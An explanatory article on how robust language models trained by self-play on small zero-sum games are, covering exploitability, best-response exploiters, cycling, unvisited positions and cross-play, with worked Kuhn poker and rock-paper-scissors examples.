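# Robustness of language models trained by self-play on zero-sum word, card and board games

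## The games and how a model is trained by playing itself

In self-play, a model learns from games against a current or recent copy of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s, and so did the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Since 2024 several research groups have applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The games are a word-guessing game, tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a bartering game. All are small and zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

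Much of the evidence comes from three projects. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPAG, which trains two openly available models on the word game Adversarial Taboo. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a game called Simple Negotiation. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker and adds Hanabi, a cooperative card game. All three groups mainly wanted to improve reasoning outside the games, so they tested playing strength less thoroughly than mathematics.

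### The four games

Adversarial Taboo comes from *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019). One player, the attacker, receives a secret target word and opens a conversation with the other, the defender. The attacker may not say the word and wins if the defender says it unwittingly. The defender has one guess, which it can use at any point, and wins by guessing the word correctly. The attacker therefore has to steer the conversation close to the word without giving it away. In one sample game from Cheng and colleagues, the word was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender lost by giving the correct answer. In another, the word was "panda". The attacker gave repeated clues about a black-and-white animal that loves bamboo, and the defender guessed the word and won.

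The two papers' rules differ in ways that change how to play well. In Yao and colleagues' version, a defender that guesses wrong can't guess again, but the game continues and may end in a tie. In SPAG, a wrong guess loses the game immediately, so guessing early is much riskier. Yao and colleagues' game also has a judge, made up of two language models, that checks whether each sentence is fluent and relevant to the conversation. Cheng and colleagues decide the winner with software that searches what each player wrote for the target word or an inflected form of it, such as the plural. Word matching takes little compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't penalize a defender that dodges every question.

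In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking cells on a three-by-three grid. The first to get three in a line wins, and a full board without a line is a draw. Both players see the whole board, and the game is always drawn if neither makes a mistake.

Kuhn poker is poker cut down to almost nothing. The deck has three cards, King, Queen and Jack, in that order of strength. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player then passes or bets one more chip. Only five sequences of moves are possible:

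| Moves in order | Result |
|---|---|
| pass, pass | the higher card wins one chip |
| pass, bet, pass | the second player wins one chip, whatever the cards |
| pass, bet, bet | the higher card wins two chips |
| bet, pass | the first player wins one chip, whatever the cards |
| bet, bet | the higher card wins two chips |

There are six ways to deal the cards and thirty possible hands, so a computer can work out perfect play exactly. Players can still bluff. A Jack always loses when the players compare cards, but a bet with a Jack wins the pot if the other player folds a Queen. In SPIRAL, a game seems to span several hands, since the sample reasoning in the paper refers to cards from earlier rounds.

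In Simple Negotiation, each player holds a stock of five goods (wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold) and values them differently from the other player. The players exchange offers and counteroffers, each trying to raise the value of its own holdings. Unlike a move in the other games, a trade can leave both players better off by their own valuations. The game is zero-sum only because Liu and colleagues score it as a win for one player and a loss for the other, or as a draw.

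### From a game to text

A language model can only read and write text, so it plays through game software that writes it a prompt before each move. Yuan and colleagues print their prompts in full. The tic-tac-toe prompt opens with the rules, then names the model's mark (X or O), draws the board as three lines of characters with underscores for empty cells, and lists every legal move as a pair of coordinates. The Kuhn poker prompt gives the model's seat, its card, the betting so far and the two options, pass and bet. The model replies with its reasoning, followed by one move between fixed markers. The software extracts the move, checks that it is legal, updates the game and writes a prompt for the other player. When the game ends, the software determines who won.

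The opponent normally sees a model's move but not its reasoning. In Adversarial Taboo, however, the move is the whole utterance, so a defender that reasons aloud may say the target word. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce example games, and they warned it against this in the defender's instructions.

SPIRAL takes its games from *TextArena*, an open-source library that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) released with 57 games and that now has more than 100. A prompt can be reworded without changing the game it describes. *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether models play equally well in different languages, translates the text of TextArena games but keeps the rules, legal moves and rewards the same. In game theory, a player's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model together with its prompt, so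 a change of wording can change the policy even when the position on the board is identical. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite their prompt in eight ways so that the model would not tie its play to one phrasing.

### Illegal moves

Models sometimes name an occupied cell or reply in a form that the software cannot read. In Yuan and colleagues' games, an unreadable reply ends the game as a loss and brings a penalty of 10, whereas a player can lose at most two chips in a hand of Kuhn poker. Benchmarks that only measure play often have more lenient rules. *Game Arena* (2026), which tests models at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, allows a few retries. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) sends an invalid move back with a reason and disqualifies a tic-tac-toe player only after more than three invalid moves. Cheng and colleagues exclude games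 in which a rule was broken when they calculate win rates.

These choices make win rates hard to compare. If a model sends an unreadable reply in one game in ten and wins half of the others, its win rate is 45% when the unreadable reply counts as a loss and 50% when the game is excluded. The difference can be far larger for weak models. Guertler and colleagues caution that results in their library reflect a model's grasp of the rules and format as well as its skill.

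Some of the improvement reported in SPIRAL probably came from the model learning to answer in a legal form. Before any self-play, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player that chose moves at random won 24.5%. In Kuhn poker the figures were 21.5% and 31.3%. It is hard to do worse than random at tic-tac-toe through bad strategy alone. Liu and colleagues do not explain the result or describe how they score illegal moves, but they do report that games lasted 1.69 moves on average at the start of training and 7.63 by step 128. Winning at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so many early games probably ended on an invalid reply. The published figures don't show how much of the later rise in win rate came from avoiding such replies.

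### One training cycle

Training repeats a loop for a few hundred rounds. In each round, the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), plays both seats in a batch of games. Only the prompts differ between the seats. When a game ends, each seat receives a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. For Kuhn poker, Yuan and colleagues instead use the number of chips won or lost, so a two-chip loss counts twice as much as a one-chip loss. The software then updates the weights, which makes the model a little more likely to write the winner's text in the same situations and a little less likely to write the loser's. The updated model plays against itself in the next round.

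The usual form of the update is a policy gradient. If $s_t$ is the prompt at turn $t$, $y_t$ the model's reply, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ the probability of that reply under weights $\theta$, and $R$ the final reward of the player in question, the weights move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient term gives the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the probability of the reply. The factor in front of it sets the size of the step and whether the step raises or lowers that probability. The reward is for the whole game, so a blunder in a game the model won is reinforced as much as the winning move. Good moves are reinforced more than bad ones only over many games, because they appear more often in games the model wins.

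That makes the signal noisy, and subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the player should expect anyway. If the first player at tic-tac-toe earns 0.4 on average, a win counts as +0.6, a draw as −0.4 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who earns −0.4 on average, a draw counts as +0.4, because a draw is better than average from that seat. The baseline makes single updates much less erratic without changing their average direction. The probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. Both Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each seat.

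Supervised fine-tuning is the main alternative to learning from rewards. The model receives finished examples, such as the moves and reasoning of a stronger player, and training makes it more likely to reproduce them word for word. The model plays no games during this training and gets no reward for winning. SPAG starts with supervised fine-tuning because the open models of the time could not reliably follow the rules of Adversarial Taboo. Cheng and colleagues first trained them to imitate the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. SPIRAL uses fine-tuning for comparison, training a second model on 25,000 games played by a larger model.

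The projects also differ in how soon they train on the games a model plays. Cheng and colleagues judged it too inefficient to generate whole conversations throughout training. Instead, they froze a copy of the model, had it play one game for each of roughly 50,000 target words, and trained on the stored games, repeating this cycle three times. Because the model's weights drift away from those of the frozen copy during each round, they reweighted the stored games by the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. SPIRAL and MARSHAL train on each batch of games straight away and then play new ones, for 400 and 200 steps respectively. This difference affects which opponents a model meets. All of them are versions of itself, but a SPAG model met three during self-play, while a SPIRAL model met a slightly different one at nearly every step.

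### Why train this way

Self-play is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning, the general name for learning from rewards, has worked well for language models in mathematics and programming, but it needs problems with known answers, which people have to collect. In a game, the rules determine who won. Guertler and colleagues describe self-play as a source of nearly unlimited training data whose difficulty rises with the learner. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so it is always about equally good. This matters because a learner gains little from an opponent it can never beat, and soon has nothing left to learn from a weak one. Liu and colleagues admit that someone still has to design a suitable game.

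Self-play also gives a reason to doubt the model's robustness, because every opponent it met during training was itself or a recent version of itself. A move that beats such an opponent is rewarded whether it is sound or only works against a player with the same habits. Liu and colleagues describe a related risk, that a model could win with a repetitive strategy without learning the skill the game should teach, though they saw no significant case of it. A rising win rate in self-play is not enough to show whether the model is learning sound play or exploiting its own habits, because the opponent changes along with it. Robustness depends on how well the trained model plays against opponents it has never met, including ones that look for its mistakes.

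## What it means for a player to be robust

A player that wins most of its games may still have a weakness that the right opponent could exploit repeatedly. In game theory, this weakness is measured by how the player does against the opponent that would do best against it. That opponent may do much better than any the player has met so far.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the first and second players' policies, and let $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's average payoff over all deals of the cards and all random choices. The second player's average payoff is then $-u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, so the first player wants $u$ to be high and the second wants it low.

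The first player's best response to a policy $\pi_2$ is the policy that earns the most against it, $\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. A best response to one opponent can fail badly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player that always chooses rock is to always choose paper, which loses every game to a player that always chooses scissors.

In a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. For a pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ this means that

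$$u(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)\qquad\text{for all }\pi_1,\pi_2.$$

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium. A zero-sum game may have many, but they all give the first player the same average payoff, the game value:

$$v=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The second player's value is $-v$. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, unlike games in general, if each player takes its policy from a different equilibrium, the two policies still form an equilibrium. One player's policy can therefore be called an equilibrium policy without specifying the opponent. Such a policy earns, on average, at least the game value of its seat against any opponent. In tic-tac-toe the value is a draw. In Kuhn poker it is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player and +1/18 for the second.

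Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. It is the amount by which a best response earns more than the game value:

$$e_2(\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)-v,\qquad e_1(\pi_1)=v-\min_{\pi_2}u(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

A policy's shortfall in one seat is the value of the game to that seat minus the policy's expected payoff against a best-responding opponent. It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other policy. A language model trained by self-play plays both seats, so it has two shortfalls. The values of the two seats, $v$ and $-v$, cancel when the shortfalls are added, so the sum can be computed even when $v$ is unknown. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides this sum by the number of players and calls the result exploitability. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in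 Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for the undivided sum, which is twice as large in a two-player game.

### Four claims about a trained player

Calling a model a strong player after training can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the model beats its training partners, which in self-play are copies of itself. Beating an earlier copy does not show that the model has improved against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous strategy each time and ending where it began.

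Testing a model against held-out opponents, whose games it never trained on, gives better evidence, but how much better depends on the opponents. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four, in which players try to line up four discs in a grid. None of the three had special training for the game, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each won all ten of its games against a player that moved at random, a result that on its own would have made all three look flawless. But each won none of its ten games against a search program that chose moves by playing out thousands of random continuations, and that program was itself imperfect.

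A player with low exploitability never loses by much to any opponent, including ones that nobody has built, but it may win only a little, even against bad opponents. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) generated 100 random second players for Kuhn poker and calculated how much a first player could win from them. The best response to each opponent won 0.576 chips per hand on average. The best equilibrium policy won 0.173, less than a third as much, even though Ganzfried chose it separately for each opponent with full knowledge of how that opponent played.

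Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games that end in a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player that loses to one very clever line of play with a player that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, since some opponent beats each of them every time. The first is obviously better, because the line that beats it is hard to find. They therefore suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win. The same point applies to tic-tac-toe and Adversarial Taboo, where a player is maximally exploitable if one trick reliably beats it.

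Finally, robustness to new wordings of the same game is separate from robustness to different opponents. Because the prompt is part of the policy, a model could play an equilibrium policy under the prompt it trained on and blunder under a paraphrase, so each measurement of exploitability holds only for the wording used in the test.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, observed a failure of this kind and named it prompt overfitting. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on two text-based tasks, moving around a grid and tidying a house. In the household task, two of the models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the prompt they had trained on. When the same information was presented in a different layout or in ordinary prose, success fell by more than 30% in some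 cases. Models trained on all four versions of the prompt performed more evenly across them, but did not match the best results of models trained on one.

Larger models with broad training seem less fragile. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways that leave the game unchanged. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every line adds up to 15, so claiming a number corresponds to marking a cell. Another version adds five to every number, and a third turns the sums into a story about crossing a river in three jumps. Performance mostly held up. With the larger numbers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose an optimal move 99% of the time, compared with 96% on the ordinary board, although it mentioned tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries.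 Two models got worse on that version, with GPT-5 nano falling from 88% to 79% and GPT-OSS 120B from 90% to 78%.

Nie and colleagues found a much larger drop when they removed familiar names. Qwen3.5-9B was perfect on textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Given unnamed tables of payoffs, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. These games were also new, so the drop reflects both the loss of familiar wording and the need to work out an unfamiliar equilibrium. None of these three studies tested a model trained by self-play on an adversarial game. They show that skill under one wording may or may not carry over to another, so each trained player needs its own test.

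### A Kuhn poker player that never bluffs

Kuhn poker is small enough to show on one page how a player can pass one demanding test and fail another. Suppose the second player is very cautious and puts in a second chip only when it holds the King, so it never bluffs. With the King, it bets if the first player passes and matches the bet if the first player bets. With the Queen or the Jack, it always passes, which gives up the pot if the first player has bet.

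We start with an opponent that plays an equilibrium policy. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) lists all the equilibria of the game. The second player has only one equilibrium policy, but the first player has infinitely many, which differ in a single number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first player opens with a bet with probability $\gamma$ when it holds the King and $\gamma/3$ when it holds the Jack, and never with the Queen. If it passes and the second player bets, it always matches the bet with the King, never with the Jack, and with probability $(1+\gamma)/3$ with the Queen. The table uses $\gamma=1$, so the first player always bets with the King, bluffs with the Jack one time in three, and matches a bet with the Queen two times in three.

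The best-responding opponent is simpler. It bets with the Jack because the cautious player folds the Queen. It passes with the Queen and folds if the second player bets, because the second player must then hold the King. In the table it also bets with the King, but passing would earn the same one chip, because the cautious player never puts in a second chip with a worse card.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Equilibrium first player earns, on average | Moves when the first player best-responds | Best-responding first player earns |
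|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1/3 | bet, pass | +1 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 | bet, bet | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | pass, pass | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 | pass, bet, pass | −1 |
| King | Jack | +1 | bet, pass | +1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | bet, pass | +1 |
| Average over the six deals | | **−1/18** | | **+1/6** |

The fractions are averages over random choices. With Jack against Queen, for example, the equilibrium player bluffs a third of the time and wins a chip, and passes two thirds of the time and loses one, for an average of −1/3.

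The six deals are equally likely. Against the equilibrium player, the first player's payoffs over the six deals add up to −1/3, an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. This is exactly the game value, so the cautious player appears to play perfectly in this match. Any other choice of $\gamma$ gives the same total, because the terms that depend on it cancel: $\gamma/3-(1+\gamma)/3=-1/3$.

Against the best-responding player the six deals add up to +1, so the first player wins 1/6 of a chip per hand. The cautious player's exploitability is therefore

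$$\frac{1}{6}-\left(-\frac{1}{18}\right)=\frac{3}{18}+\frac{1}{18}=\frac{2}{9}.$$

Over a thousand hands, the same policy would win about 56 chips from the equilibrium player and lose about 167 to the best-responding one.

### What an equilibrium opponent can miss

The equilibrium player does not expose the cautious player's two mistakes because neither loses extra chips against it on average. When the cautious player holds the Queen and faces a bet, the equilibrium player, who moves first, must have the King or the Jack. It bets the King three times as often as the Jack, so the bet is a bluff one time in four. Matching the bet wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, an average loss of one chip, which is the same as the loss from folding.

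The other decision comes when the cautious player holds the Jack and the first player has passed. With $\gamma=1$ the first player would have bet the King, so it must hold the Queen. A bluff wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, so it again loses one chip on average. Passing always loses one chip. In both positions the two moves are equally good against this opponent, so the cautious player loses nothing by always choosing the same one. It would do worse only against an opponent that noticed the habit and adapted to it.

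This holds well beyond Kuhn poker. A move that an equilibrium player would sometimes make loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, however predictably a player makes it. An equilibrium opponent can punish only blunders, moves that no equilibrium player would make, such as folding the King. Such blunders are common in games generally. *Mistakes in Games* (2019) examined zero-sum games with random payoffs and found that nearly half of all strategies in the larger ones were mistakes, including many that look reasonable because no single alternative is always better. An equilibrium opponent is thus a useful test of basic competence, and Yuan and colleagues use such opponents for MARSHAL.

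Two results illustrate how much weakness such a test can miss. Ganzfried's random Kuhn players did blunder, and the equilibrium policy earned 0.229 chips per hand more than the game value against them. The best response earned 0.632 more, so the equilibrium policy exposed only a little over a third of their weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a player for Leduc poker, a slightly larger toy game. It lost 0.72 chips per game to a player close to equilibrium, but its true exploitability was 2.39 chips per seat, slightly worse than that of a player choosing moves at random.

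### Why a model always breaks even with its own copy

Self-play games produce a win rate of their own, and it says nothing at all about quality. Let a model play a copy of itself, with the same weights and prompts, and swap seats so that each copy plays first equally often. Whatever one copy earns in a game, the other loses. If the model earns $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ on average in the first seat, it earns $-u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ in the second, and

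$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u(\pi_1,\pi_2)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-u(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big)=0.$$

When a model plays against itself, its expected win rate across both seats is 50%, counting a draw as half a win. This is true whether it plays tic-tac-toe at random or plays perfectly and draws every game. Results from a single seat can change during training, but a change may mean either that the model has improved in one seat or that it has got worse in the other.

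The same cancellation can stop a model from learning. Nie and colleagues prove that if the software scores one reply as both players' move and pools the two opposite rewards, the game's learning signal is exactly zero in a common form of policy-gradient training. SPIRAL and MARSHAL avoid this because the model writes separate replies for each player and each player has its own baseline.

Researchers need to test a model against an opponent from outside the training run, or measure its exploitability directly, to learn more than whether it beats an earlier version of itself.

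### How to measure exploitability

A computer can find the best response exactly in a tiny game. It needs the policy's move probabilities in every information state, which is everything a player can see when it has to move. In Kuhn poker, that is the player's own card and the bets so far, which gives twelve information states, six for each player. The computer starts from the last decisions in the game and works backwards. At each one, it uses the policy's probabilities to calculate how likely the opponent is to hold each card, finds the average payoff of each available move, and keeps the better move. Ganzfried instead finds the best response with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution when all the constraints are linear.

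When a language model reasons before it moves, nobody can read its move probabilities directly, so a researcher has to estimate them by giving it the same prompt many times and counting the moves. A hundred replies give a probability near one half only to within about ten percentage points, so even an "exact" figure for a language model contains sampling error. Twelve prompts are manageable, but if one game spans several hands, as it seems to in SPIRAL, the prompt may also contain the earlier hands, and there are soon too many different situations to sample.

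For other kinds of players, exact calculation works in games far larger than Kuhn poker. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate exact exploitability for Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, and for a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, which has about 23 million. They don't attempt it for the bluffing game Liar's Dice, which has more than $10^{20}$ information states.

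In games of that size, researchers look for a policy's weaknesses by freezing it and using reinforcement learning to train a second player, the exploiter, to beat it. Timbers and colleagues note that freezing one player turns the game into an ordinary single-player problem, because the frozen policy behaves like part of the environment. Researchers then estimate exploitability as the exploiter's average winnings minus the game value.

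That estimate is only a lower bound, because the true figure depends on the best possible opponent and the exploiter is just one opponent. A heavy win for the exploiter shows that the policy has a real weakness, but if the exploiter fails, either the policy is sound or the exploiter didn't learn well enough, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

An exploiter can fall far short of measuring a player's true exploitability even when the player's weakness is obvious. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained exploiter on some deliberately foolish policies in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em. Against a player that matches every bet regardless of its cards, it found only 69% of the true exploitability, while an older method built on knowledge of poker found 99%. Against a player that moved at random, the trained exploiter found 99% and the older method 65%. Using several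 different kinds of exploiters and reporting the best result is therefore safer than relying on one.

Exploiters have found weaknesses in most of the players that researchers have tested them on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the video game Street Fighter, exploiters trained to convergence won more than half their matches against the best policy from every training method compared. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports progress with Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Self-play had evidently made Solly harder to beat, but it is less clear how much weakness remained, because a better player's faults may also be harder for an exploiter of limited skill to find.

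### Why free text makes the search harder

A player in Kuhn poker has two moves at every decision, while a move in Adversarial Taboo can be anything the player writes. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can produce about $10^{94}$ different strings of twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try, and a conversation consists of several strings in a row. Backward calculation is impossible because a computer could not list all the moves.

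Nobody knows the game value of Adversarial Taboo either. Limiting the length of the conversation makes the game finite, so a value exists, but no one can compute it. If an attacker beats a frozen defender 70% of the time, we cannot tell how much of that comes from the defender's faults and how much from an advantage that any attacker would have. Adding the results from both seats avoids this problem because the value cancels, but it requires a good exploiter for each seat.

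One way to handle a very large number of moves is to group similar ones. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, which studies a party game where two hidden werewolves try to mislead five villagers. They collected a language model's statements from many games, grouped those with similar meanings, and treated each group as a single move, such as accusing someone or pretending to hold a special role. This made the game small enough for an equilibrium-finding algorithm. However, they point out that a player who is optimal within any limited set of moves can still lose to a statement outside it. They therefore retrain the language model and collect new statements in each round, which widens the set, though it always remains incomplete.

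A trained exploiter has a similar problem. It usually has to be a language model too, so that it can write sensible sentences, and it learns only from what it tries. If the defender's weakness is an odd phrasing or a change of language that the exploiter almost never produces, the exploiter may train for a long time without finding that weakness, because it has no win to reinforce. It may also share habits with the defender, especially if both started from the same model. A trained exploiter's failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety in Adversarial Taboo than in poker, but a successful attack is equally strong evidence of a weakness in either game.

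## Why self-play can leave weaknesses it does not reveal

There is a natural argument that self-play removes weaknesses, even ones that are hard to find. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so it gets stronger whenever the learner does. A stronger opponent exploits mistakes that a weaker one would miss, and training makes those mistakes rarer. As they disappear, play approaches an equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy.

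Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give two reasons to hope that self-play makes a system robust. Image classifiers become somewhat more robust when they train on images altered to fool them, and idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also expect self-play to find and remove the exploits that are easy to discover.

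In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game's value in expectation against any opponent, but self-play may not reach such a policy. A player can keep beating its previous version without getting closer to equilibrium, and its copy can exploit mistakes only in positions that the two reach during play.

### Cycling

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its current copy cycles forever through rock, paper and scissors, and each of these policies is as exploitable as possible.

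Learning in small steps does not solve the problem. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities with which the player chooses rock, paper and scissors. Against a copy of itself, rock earns $s-p$ on average, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. In a standard model of gradual learning, the replicator dynamics, each probability grows at a rate set by what its move earns:

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(s-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(r-s),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=s(p-r).$$

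The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product $r\,p\,s$ never changes. At the equilibrium, where each move has probability 1/3, the product is 1/27. A player that starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 keeps a product of 1/32, so it circles the equilibrium without reaching it. With updates of finite size, as in real training, the product shrinks a little at each step and the player drifts outwards, towards almost always choosing a single move.

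*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in larger games. Without further measures, policy-gradient learners in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, and hidden information encourages cycles. In Kuhn poker, for example, if the second player always folds a Queen to a bet, the first player should bluff with every Jack. The second player should then call with the Queen, after which the first player should stop bluffing and the second player can go back to folding. Tic-tac-toe is safer in this respect because perfect play needs no random choices.

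### Why fictitious play converges only on average

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, deals with cycling by having the learner find a best response to the average of all its past policies in each round. A rock-paper-scissors player that uses this method, starts with rock and breaks ties by switching moves will play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times in its first twelve moves.

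| Rounds played | Latest policy | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response earns against the average | Best response earns against the latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 6 | scissors | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 9 | rock | 4/9, 2/9, 3/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 12 | paper | 4/12, 5/12, 3/12 | 1/12 | 1 |

After $n$ rounds, a best response earns $1/n$ per game against the average policy, so the average policy gets steadily closer to equilibrium. The latest policy never improves, because it is always a single move, and an opponent that knows the move wins every time.

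The mathematical guarantee covers only the average of past policies. Rudolph and colleagues explain that playing this average means picking one past policy at random before each game and following it to the end. Researchers who train by self-play usually release the latest weights instead. To play the average with a language model, they would have to keep many old sets of weights or train another model to imitate them all.

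Fictitious play can also be slow. Rudolph and colleagues ran it for 512 rounds, with exact best responses, on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. Fictitious play's exploitability was still 0.10, about 250 times that of the best method they ran for the same number of rounds. In a game too large for exact calculation, each round requires a full training run to find an approximate best response.

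Ordinary self-play resembles fictitious play without the averaging, because the model plays only against its latest version. The convergence proofs that support the hopeful argument therefore do not apply to it.

### Positions that neither copy reaches

Even if the learner never cycles, self-play may not cover every situation it could face. The policy-gradient update is a sum over the situations that occurred in the training games. If neither copy brings about a certain position or writes a certain phrase, training never rewards or penalizes the model's response to it. That response is a by-product of what the model learned elsewhere, and may be good or bad.

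Self-play can easily miss a rare attack. SPAG ran three rounds of self-play on about 50,000 target words, or roughly 150,000 games. An opening line that the attacker writes once in a million games would occur an average of 0.15 times across all of them, so the defender would most likely never see it, but an outside attacker could use it in every game.

A gap is dangerous only if an opponent can steer the game into it. In Adversarial Taboo this is easy because attackers choose their own words. In a board game it also depends on the player's moves, but Go programs have long had gaps that opponents can reach. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group of stones with no free points next to it is captured. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program trained by self-play,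 often mishandled ladders, a common capturing pattern that beginners learn early.

People who train Go programs have dealt with such gaps by starting some self-play games from positions that the program would not reach by itself. *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release page for the open-source program KataGo, describes networks that took 5% to 10% of their data from human games and other outside sources, mainly as starting positions. One aim was to help KataGo handle a complicated opening called the flying dagger. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern programs and describes similar training on a difficult Go problem. In both cases, someone had to know or guess which positions the program played badly.

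*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a different kind of unfamiliar situation. An adversary removes selected legal moves from players trained by self-play, in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and other games. The players did badly, and further training did not restore their performance. Within the Leduc family, the adversary's advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a 50-state version to 4.8 times in a 5,531-state version. Since this adversary changes the rules, the result is only weak evidence of what an ordinary opponent could do.

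### Players that fit their training partners

Cycling and poor coverage can each make a player do well against the partner it learned with and badly against others. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) tested for this by repeating the same training several times with different random seeds. Each run produced two players that had learned together. They then used cross-play, matching players from different runs.

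One of their games was laser tag, in which a player scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, players from the same run scored 30.4 points between them, while players from different runs scored 20.0, or 34.2% less. The drop was 62.5% and 71.7% on two larger maps, where players saw a smaller share of the map. It was only 0.3% in an apple-gathering game and 2.2% in a pathfinding game, presumably because those games need little coordination.

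The drops in score are striking because the players differed only in their random seeds. But the score adds both players' points together, and a player loses no points when hit, so the game as scored is not zero-sum. The result shows that learned behaviour can depend heavily on the partner, but not how much an opponent could gain by exploiting that behaviour.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the falls to between 5.5% and 15.0% by training each player against a mixture of earlier policies. They also point out that even a player trained against equilibrium mixtures can be unprepared for positions that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

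Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, reports a collapse in performance in a zero-sum game. Two players move around a ten-by-ten grid, colouring the squares they stand on, and can lock a square so that the other player cannot take it back. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two separate networks against each other with a common policy-gradient method. After 8,000 games, one network won 73.5% of its test games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6%, far less than a second random player would have won. Throughout the collapse, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%.

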